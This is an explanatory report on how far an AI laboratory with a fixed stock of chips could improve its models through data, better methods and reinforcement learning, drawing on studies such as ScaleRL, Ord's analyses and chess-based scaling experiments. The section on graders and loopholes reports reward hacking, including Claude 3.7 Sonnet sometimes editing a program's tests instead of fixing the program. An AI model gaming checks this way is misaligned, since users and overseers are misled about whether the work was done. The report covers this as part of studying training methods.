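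A freeze on chips would keep the shortage of training text from growing, because a run of the same size needs no more text than the last one. A larger run would bring the shortage back. If the laboratory moved all its experiment chips to the final run, making it five times larger, the sparse model would need about 214 trillion tokens, nearly the whole unfiltered archive. Stricter filtering also worsens the shortage, because it leaves fewer pages and the model must train on each one more times.

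Synthetic text could fill the gap, and chips are not the main obstacle to producing it. If the 317,000 A100s assumed earlier ran a 70-billion-parameter model at a fifth of their maximum writing speed, they could rewrite 40 trillion tokens in about 11 days. It is less clear whether rewriting adds enough new information, which Patel and Han did not test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether data shortages would stop AI progress from accelerating, and concluded that they would only slow it.

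### The example laboratory's gain from better methods

A cautious estimate for the laboratory is 1.5 times a year, slightly below the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured for data and recipes together, in case the public web has already been filtered well. A generous estimate is the historical rate of 3 times a year, which assumes that researchers find new methods suited to runs of a fixed size. The higher figures from Epoch AI and MIRI include gains from RL and from learning from stronger models, so using them would count those gains twice.

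Over three years, these rates compound to factors of 3.4 and 27. These factors apply to the FLOP in the run, so they are separate from the throughput gains, and they hold only if the laboratory's experiments keep producing improvements at the same pace. With the same 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the final run after three years would be equivalent to a run of between 7.8 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the starting level of algorithmic efficiency.

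## Scaling reinforcement learning

The estimates for better data and methods left out gains from reinforcement learning (RL). Further gains from RL on a fixed stock of chips depend on how much each multiple of compute improves a model and how many multiples remain.

### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL recipe called ScaleRL in enough detail to follow a single training step. Most of the paper's experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using 80 GB200 chips, of which 64 only generated rollouts and 16 updated the model.

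Each step begins with 48 problems. The chips used for generation produce 16 rollouts per problem, 768 in all. Each rollout can have up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of final solution. If the reasoning runs too long, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is up, and the model has to answer.

A program then checks each final answer and scores it +1 or −1. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If 12 are right, the average is +0.5 and each right attempt has an advantage of only +0.5. A right attempt at a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a right attempt at an easy one.

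The training chips process the rollouts again and adjust the parameters so that tokens from correct attempts become more likely and tokens from wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a correct attempt also becomes more likely. The generating chips may have used parameters from several updates earlier. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with a cap so that no single token dominates. The training chips then send the new parameters to the generating chips.

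This procedure leaves most of the chips' arithmetic units idle. One pass through the problems took about 1,000 steps and 1,500 chip-hours, or 1.5 chip-hours a step. Even if every rollout ran to full length, a step would involve only about 11 million tokens. At two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on it, that comes to

11 million tokens × 8 operations × 8 billion parameters ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

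A GB200 could do about 1.35 × 10^19 operations in 1.5 hours at its 16-bit peak, so utilisation is 5 per cent or less. Denain and Wu's wider range for RL, 1 to 10 per cent, looks realistic for research code like this. A leading developer with better-tuned software probably achieves higher utilisation.

Older recipes waste some compute by making the training chips wait while the generating chips finish a large batch. ScaleRL's generating chips produce rollouts continuously and switch to new parameters as soon as they arrive, even in the middle of a rollout. Khatri and colleagues found that this reached about the same final performance with much less compute. Compute is also wasted when all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, because the model learns nothing from rollouts that the chips have already generated. To reduce this waste, ScaleRL permanently drops any problem that the model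 solves in at least 90 per cent of its attempts.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems they had held back from training. They fitted this law to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is an S-shape. Rearranging the formula shows what B does:

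gain made ÷ gain remaining = (C ÷ C_mid)^B

For the largest run, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 10^1.70, or about 50. The table uses a starting level of 0.25.

| Compute, GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 0.333 |
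| 10,909 | 50% | 0.448 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 0.567 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.617 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.636 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 0.645 |

To test the law, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. The measured pass rate closely followed the prediction. However, the law predicted a rise of only about 2 points over that stretch, so the test mainly confirmed that progress would nearly stop. The test is still useful because a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, failed it. Fitted to the same data, the power law predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

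The ceiling is specific to one model and one training recipe, and several changes raised it. Lengthening rollouts from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. Larger batches had a similar effect. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the small model's RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that such laws hold the pretrained model fixed, so they cannot be used to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and RL.

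Near the ceiling, a developer with a fixed stock of chips gains almost nothing by using more compute, and most ways to raise the ceiling increase the compute each run needs. But some changes to the recipe need almost no extra compute. In one early version, calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 because it removed small mismatches between the generating and training software.

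It is less clear how soon real runs reach a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a constant amount for each multiple of compute. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before the plateau. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics and noisier in coding and planning. Beyond that range, the two laws' predictions soon diverge. Fitting the simpler law to the 10,909-hour and 25,000-hour points in the table gives a pass rate of 1.10 at a million hours, which is impossible.

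Another October study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), tested predictions over a longer range, though with game-playing agents instead of language models. The researchers trained agents on a space shooter and a survival game, fitted laws to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, and checked them at 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest of those runs. Their laws predicted game scores poorly but did better with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, calculated here by comparing agents' scores on the same levels.

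The rating rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. At that rate, an agent with ten times the compute of another beats it on nearly 80 per cent of levels. At 100 times the compute, both agents fell about 80 points short of the prediction. That is a modest error for such a long extrapolation, but both agents would fall short if returns were starting to flatten. Zheng and colleagues used a single algorithm, and they doubt that one law holds for every RL environment. In the survival game, a smaller model beat a larger one for part of the range.

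Both sets of experiments are much smaller than a commercial run. The ScaleRL test used 100,000 GB200-hours, or about 250,000 H100-hours. If the example laboratory used half of its 100,000 final-run chips for RL, those chips would do that much work in five hours.

### Reinforcement learning against longer answers

The main evidence from a leading developer is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both plot o1's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, against the logarithm of compute, with one showing the compute used for RL and the other the compute used to answer.

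In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the slopes for RL and inference compute. By his reading, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while 100 times more inference raised it from about 20 to 80. He treats the first slope as half the second, so going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL alone would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL compute. By the same reasoning, multiplying RL compute by x is worth multiplying inference by the square root of x, so a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about three times as many tokens per answer.

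The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,300 times the compute.

Ord checked the rule against later models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows scores on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, close to the same slope. OpenAI's charts also show o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of software repair and graduate-level science, but this is weaker evidence because Ord inferred the increase in GPT-5's RL compute from the rule he was testing.

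He then extended the rule to pretraining. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more training compute, about one GPT generation, improves performance roughly as much as 1,000 times more inference. Squaring 1,000 gives a million times more RL compute for the same gain. The estimate combines two rough rules from different kinds of models, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Ord offers a possible explanation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 65,000. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training because much of the text is predictable. An RL rollout scored only as right or wrong gives at most one bit, however long it is. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits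 per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a million tokens, as in long software tasks, it is about 3 million times less.

Even one bit is the best case, which occurs when the model succeeds half the time. If p is the success rate, the information in each result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 99 per cent. Training a mostly reliable model to be almost perfectly reliable is therefore especially slow.

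The argument has gaps, some of which Ord raises himself. The calculation gives only the most a model could learn. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per rollout, and a bit about whether the model solved its task is worth more than a bit about the wording of a random web comment. In an online discussion of his essay, *How well does RL scale*, a commenter objected that if RL is less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, its curve moves to the right on a logarithmic chart but keeps the same slope. The slope would fall only if information per token dropped during training. It does drop somewhat, because rollouts get longer, but Ord accepted that this could not explain the whole difference.

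In February 2026, Epoch AI replied to the comparison of slopes, arguing that a few points read off a chart with the numbers removed from its compute axis cannot support a strong conclusion. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small share of training costs.

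The complaint about the axis is weaker now, because Ord's later version includes a copy of the chart on which OpenAI marked the multiples, and they confirm the 100-fold range. The point about methods is stronger. Doubling the slope of o1's RL chart would give 33 points for each tenfold increase, slightly more than the 30 points from inference, which would close Ord's gap. But ScaleRL's advantage comes from a small model with far less compute, and a steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner.

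Another objection in the online discussion was that the comparison undervalues RL. Longer answers from an old model stop helping at some point, and RL raises the level at which this happens, although researchers dispute how far it creates new abilities. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that the developer then has to pay for it every time someone uses the model.

The figure of 10,000 should therefore count as an estimate for one company's early methods on one kind of test. Several sets of experiments support the broader finding that each tenfold increase in RL compute produces a roughly constant gain, up to a ceiling. Ord's argument about total compute doesn't depend on the exact slope. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by about 9 per cent. If the two use equal amounts, the same increase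 multiplies the total by 5.5.

### How far developers have scaled it

DeepSeek gave the clearest public figure for the RL compute of an early reasoning model. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without first fine-tuning on example solutions, used about 100,000 H800-hours of RL, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute by Khatri and colleagues' count. Epoch AI had estimated R1's RL at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20 per cent of pretraining. The estimates are for different models, but the higher one looks doubtful because an H800 would perform only 3.6 × 10^23 operations in 100,000 hours at its full 16-bit peak, and RL runs at a small fraction of the peak.

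Some other early reasoning models used even less. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, and that the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was less than 0.01 per cent. Both models had first trained on reasoning examples written by stronger models, so they are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reach the frontier.

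RL compute grew fast from this small base. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much as o1 and came out four months later. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year at the time, and progress in reasoning might slow.

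xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have got there within two months. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. In his first version of the argument, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase in RL. By November he allowed for one or two.

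Developers have published little since then about the size of their RL runs, so it is hard to tell when the others caught up. The slowdown that Epoch AI thought possible hasn't clearly appeared. Better RL methods and tasks could explain part of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, but the finding doesn't separate their effect from that of other improvements.

With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate after RL catches up would be close to zero instead of fourfold a year, so a developer that froze its chips then would have much less room to scale RL than one that froze them in early 2025.

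### Tasks, graders and loopholes

More RL compute is only useful if the developer has tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. If the model makes N attempts at a task, each with a probability p of success, the chance of getting such a mixture is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 50 per cent of the time is almost certain to solve it at least once in 16 attempts. The chance falls to 56 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) calculate in *CoScale-RL* that a model might need 10,000 or more attempts at a problem it solves 0.1 per cent of the time before the training updates become stable. They therefore use a problem in RL only once the model solves it at least 5 per cent of the time, and drop it above 70 per cent. If a problem is still too hard, they first fine-tune the model on several worked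 solutions to it. The method raised a very small model's accuracy on four mathematics tests to an average of 3.76 times its starting level, but hardly changed its score on general reasoning puzzles.

Tasks therefore become too easy to be useful as the model improves, and the developer needs harder ones. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen model on fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of RL. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable, and finding such questions took a lot of filtering and repeated inference. Laboratories also hire people with doctorates in science, through recruiters such as Mercor and Scale AI, to write questions and marking guides.

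A large run would use up tasks quickly. If 40,000 of the example laboratory's H100s generated rollouts for 90 days at 500 tokens a second each, about half of the ceiling for a 70-billion-parameter model, they would produce about 1.6 × 10^14 tokens. At 10,000 tokens a rollout and 16 rollouts each time a problem is used, that is enough for about a billion uses of a problem, counting repeats. The largest ScaleRL run went through its 53,000 problems about 18 times. At the same rate of reuse, the laboratory would need about 54 million problems.

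Longer tasks reduce the number needed. With a million tokens per rollout, the laboratory would need about 540,000 tasks, but each would be a substantial piece of work with its own software environment. Developers rarely disclose what they pay for such tasks. At an assumed $500 each, the set would cost $270 million, nearly as much as the low estimate of $324 million for renting the chips for the whole final run.

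Agentic tasks also need somewhere to run, such as a browser or a copy of a software project. Patel and AJ note that most of these environments run on servers with ordinary processors instead of AI chips. If the environments respond slowly or crash, the AI chips sit idle. A computer-use task can take several hours, which also lengthens each round of training. A laboratory could keep adding ordinary servers during a freeze that affected only AI chips, but a blockade of Taiwan would probably cut the supply of both.

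When no program can check the result, scoring a task is harder than running it. Developers then use another model as the judge and give it a marking guide. For a set of health questions, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the guides. Such judges make RL possible in many more fields, but they make mistakes and use compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), a study of how to spend a roughly fixed RL budget, therefore includes the judge's compute in that budget.

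Grading errors increase the number of rollouts a laboratory needs. If a model succeeds half the time and the grader misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the formula used in Ord's argument gives 0.53 bits of information per score about whether the attempt succeeded, instead of the one bit a perfect grader would provide. The laboratory would then need roughly twice as many rollouts to get the same information.

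A consistent mistake in the reward is worse than a random one, because the model learns to exploit it. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designer intended. In an early robotics experiment, researchers rewarded an arm for how high it raised the bottom face of a red block, expecting it to stack the block on a blue one, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for a program instead of fixing the program. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced this in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring.

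Scaling up reinforcement learning makes loopholes in the reward easier to find. The largest ScaleRL run produced about 15 million rollouts, so a trick that a model found once in 100,000 attempts would turn up about 150 times, and each update after a success would make it more likely. The training score then keeps rising while the intended skill does not, so developers have to compare training scores with separate tests and read samples of the rollouts.

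A gap between training scores and other test results can also appear without cheating. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept improving after results on outside benchmarks had stalled. Ord suspects that this narrowness will become more common, because RL teaches a model much more about the tasks it practises than about anything else.

### The example laboratory's room for more RL

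If RL gets half of the final-run chips (50,000 H100-equivalents) for 90 days at 10 per cent utilisation, it uses about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Over three years, better software could raise RL throughput by a factor of 1.5 to 3, while failures would remove 9 to 25 per cent of the chips. The laboratory could then do 1.1 to 2.7 times as much RL per run.

At o1's slope of about 16.5 points per tenfold increase, that would add 1 to 7 points to a benchmark score in the middle of its range. By Ord's rule, it is about equivalent to letting the original model write 1.06 to 1.65 times as many tokens per answer. If better methods doubled the slope, as ScaleRL did relative to GRPO, the gain would be 2 to 14 points.

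The laboratory could make one larger jump by giving RL all the experiment chips and the rest of the final-run chips. RL would then have 500,000 chips, a tenfold increase worth about 16 points, which is similar to the step from o1 to o3. Like enlarging the final run, this would work only once and stop all experiments for 90 days, but it would also stop pretraining. Staff could still write better tasks and repair graders, since that work depends much more on skilled people than on new chips.

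## Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

If the example laboratory used all its research chips for reinforcement learning (RL), it would have no new pretrained model at the end of the 90 days. The best split of its training budget between pretraining and RL depends on how much additional compute would improve the model at each stage, and on how far RL can make up for a weaker pretrained model.

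### Equal returns at the margin

Suppose that a model's test score rises by x points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P, and by y points for each tenfold increase in RL compute Q:

score = constant + x × log₁₀ P + y × log₁₀ Q

An extra chip-hour then adds points in proportion to x ÷ P if it goes to pretraining and y ÷ Q if it goes to RL. A laboratory gets the most from a fixed budget when the two are equal, because otherwise it could gain by moving chips from one stage to the other. This gives

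best RL share = Q ÷ (P + Q) = y ÷ (x + y)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points in pretraining and 10 in RL, the best share of compute for RL is 25 per cent. The formula also explains why developers rushed into RL after o1. At these rates, when RL gets only 1 per cent of the budget, an extra chip-hour of RL adds 33 times as many points as an extra chip-hour of pretraining. That advantage shrinks as RL's share grows, and disappears at 25 per cent.

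RL's low utilisation doesn't change the best share of compute to give it. If RL gets a third as many operations out of each chip-hour as pretraining does, the score drops by the same amount at every split. The best share is therefore a share of chip-hours, which a fixed stock of chips limits.

The formula treats the two stages as independent, though, and RL starts from whatever pretraining has produced.

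### The chess experiments

Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues measured this dependence in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026. They used chess because training dozens of large language models with different compute splits would be far too expensive. Small models can learn to play chess reasonably well, and a program can check every move.

Their models went through the same stages as a language model. In pretraining, each model learned to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, a chess site. The researchers then fine-tuned it on puzzles with worked reasoning, written as possible lines of play instead of words. Finally, they trained it with RL on more puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

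They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP each. For the RL experiments they took four of these sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and started RL from copies saved after different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, to which they fitted the law

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt after RL compute C. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the value of R at C_ref and depends only on the pretraining loss L. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

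Longer pretraining raised both the pass rate at the reference amount of RL and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. Cutting the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the fitted pass rate at the reference amount from about 14 to 24 per cent. The gain from RL grew with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. In the fits, a model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains about 1.7 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in RL.

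Pretraining also seems to raise the level at which RL stops helping. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to show a plateau. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent of puzzles solved, and models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

To find the best split, Shen and colleagues compared runs with the same total compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute used for RL in the best runs rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total grew. At small budgets, a weakly pretrained model gains so little from RL that extra pretraining is the better use of compute. At larger budgets, the returns to pretraining diminish, so the best split gives RL a larger share.

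The fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes. The best RL share rises from about 20 per cent at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28 per cent at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is best. By the simple formula, these shares imply that a tenfold increase in RL compute was worth between 25 and 39 per cent as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Results hardly change near the optimum, so the best share is not sharply defined.

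The law was fairly accurate within the range of the experiments. When the researchers left out one run, refitted the law and predicted the missing results, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. The error rose to about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest size. The law is therefore least reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to, which are the models a developer would use it to predict.

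They also repeated part of the study with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on text rich in mathematics, saved 14 copies at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each copy the same fine-tuning and RL. Again, the copies with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster. This supports the link between pretraining and RL gains, but it doesn't show the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute, because the researchers did not compare different splits.

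The exact shares may not carry over to large language models. A chess model needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world, and each puzzle has one correct solution. The loss also fell much faster with extra data in chess than it does in language, so returns to pretraining may diminish at a different point. The example laboratory's final run is more than a million times larger than any of these runs, and Shen and colleagues warn that the trend may differ at larger scale.

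### Whether RL creates new abilities

The best split also depends on what RL does to a pretrained model, which researchers dispute. Some think it only makes the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The pretrained model would then limit what RL can achieve, which favours giving more compute to pretraining. Others think RL can create abilities that the pretrained model lacks, which favours giving more compute to RL.

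Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

With a single attempt, the models did better after RL. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 attempts before RL than after it. Even an RL-trained model that began with a lead of nearly 30 per cent lost it as the number of attempts grew.

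Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of 100 problems 2 per cent of the time. It will solve about two of them on the first attempt but about 92 within 128 attempts. If RL then makes it solve 70 of them every time and the other 30 never, it will solve 70 however many attempts it makes.

Lucky guesses explain little of the original models' success. A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems before RL and to 23 of 25 after.

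They also tested six RL algorithms, and all gave similar results, well short of what the original model could solve in 256 attempts. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning.

Even if RL only sharpens what a model can already do, it is valuable on a fixed stock of chips. To get the benefit of 128 attempts from a model without RL, the example laboratory would need up to 128 times the serving compute and a reliable way to pick out the right answer. RL makes the model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, and the laboratory uses the training compute only once.

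The chess experiments suggest that sharpening is only part of what RL does. Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, a single formula that exaggerates them should describe most of the change. The best such formula explained about 17 per cent of it.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three. In one puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95 per cent probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one, and during RL the right move became its most probable move. But RL also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, and for the larger models pass@16 hardly rose and sometimes fell.

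These findings conflict less than they seem to. A move with a 3 per cent probability has about a 98 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the model could already find it. Shen and colleagues count the same change as a discovery.

The distinction between sharpening existing skills and teaching new ones matters even less for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 98 per cent, the model completes the task 36 per cent of the time. RL has only sharpened skills the model already had, yet no practical number of attempts by the original model would match the result.

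Other experiments have given mixed results. In Shen and colleagues' summary, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL combines pretrained skills into new ones, while Sun and colleagues (2025) saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities when it trains on tasks in a planned order, or curriculum.

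Evidence from a commercial model also goes against the pure sharpening view. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains a family of coding models called Composer. In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), both the average result and the best of several attempts improved throughout RL. This is a company's claim about its own model, but it fits Yue and colleagues' suggestion that more RL, and tasks with many steps, might overcome the limit they found. Composer's RL was large and consisted of long coding tasks, while Yue and colleagues' experiments used smaller open models that mostly answered in one go.

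If Yue and colleagues are right, the example laboratory should move chips back to pretraining once its model reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. If Cursor's result is typical, RL would remain useful for longer. In the chess experiments, though, even RL that found new moves worked better when it started from a stronger pretrained model.

### OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5

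OpenAI's record is the strongest evidence that a developer can improve its models without larger pretraining runs. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and they attribute 18 months of improvement entirely to post-training and more RL compute. The latest model they cover, GPT-5.2, matched or beat human experts on about 71 per cent of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work in 44 occupations.

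This claim comes from analysts at SemiAnalysis, not from OpenAI. If it is true, OpenAI built several generations of flagship models by applying RL to one base model. But OpenAI may not have chosen this approach freely. Kourabi and Patel say that the company had pretraining problems, since fixed, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

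OpenAI released one much larger pretrained model, GPT-4.5, in early 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and probably used less training compute, according to an outside estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If that is right, GPT-5 broke with the hundredfold growth in compute between earlier GPT generations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. That would take the example laboratory's 100,000 final-run chips about 13 months.

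Epoch AI explains the reversal with illustrative round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, newer reasoning methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

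Extra RL was a bargain by comparison with extra pretraining. Epoch AI judged that tripling the post-training, for another $4 million, would be at least as useful as tripling the pretraining, for another $400 million.

Pretraining still worked, but RL offered similar gains for much less money. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, used Meta's Llama 3 family to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for about ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been disappointed because GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

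OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same RL. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because each RL experiment takes more compute on a larger model, good tasks take months to collect, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably used more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

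A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could copy the smaller final training run, but it could not also nearly double its R&D compute.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor has published more than most developers about how it divides its training compute. The table shows the scores Cursor reported for its models on two public coding benchmarks, along with the open model that Composer 2 and 2.5 are built on.

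| Model | What changed | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Same base, 20 times the RL | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI's open model | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 plus more pretraining and RL | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | Same base as Composer 2, more training | 79.8 | 69.3 |

The comparison between Composer 1 and 1.5 comes closest to isolating the effect of RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that RL was scaled 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. The scores rose by 9.0 and 7.9 points, or about 6 to 7 points for each tenfold increase in RL. That is less than half the slope of o1's RL chart, though the tests are too different for a close comparison. Other changes may also explain some of the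 gain, such as training the model to summarise its own work when it runs out of context space.

Composer 2 gained another 7.8 and 13.8 points. It had a new base model, further pretraining on code and a new round of reinforcement learning, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

Cursor tested the link between pretraining and RL separately, on a smaller open Qwen model from Alibaba. It gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same kind of fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The copies with a lower loss on Cursor's own code earned a higher reward after RL. The result rests on only three copies, but it agrees with the chess experiments and comes from realistic programming.

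Composer 2.5 kept the Kimi K2.5 base and gained 6.1 and 7.6 points over Composer 2. Cursor states on its product page, *介绍 Composer 2.5* ("Introducing Composer 2.5"), that 85 per cent of the model's compute went into additional training and RL. That figure covers more than RL. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe, which includes further pretraining on code.

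The 85 per cent figure is also poor evidence about the best split. Moonshot AI had already pretrained the base model and released it publicly, so Cursor could put all its own compute into later stages. A laboratory that pretrains its own models has to count the compute for both pretraining and the later stages.

Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times Composer 2.5's total compute, which suggests that the base model had become a limit. The size of the new run is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the pretraining of K2.5's predecessor, Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took about the same and accounts for 15 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute, the total was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten times that is 2 × 10^26, close to the example laboratory's final run.

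### How much pretraining size still matters

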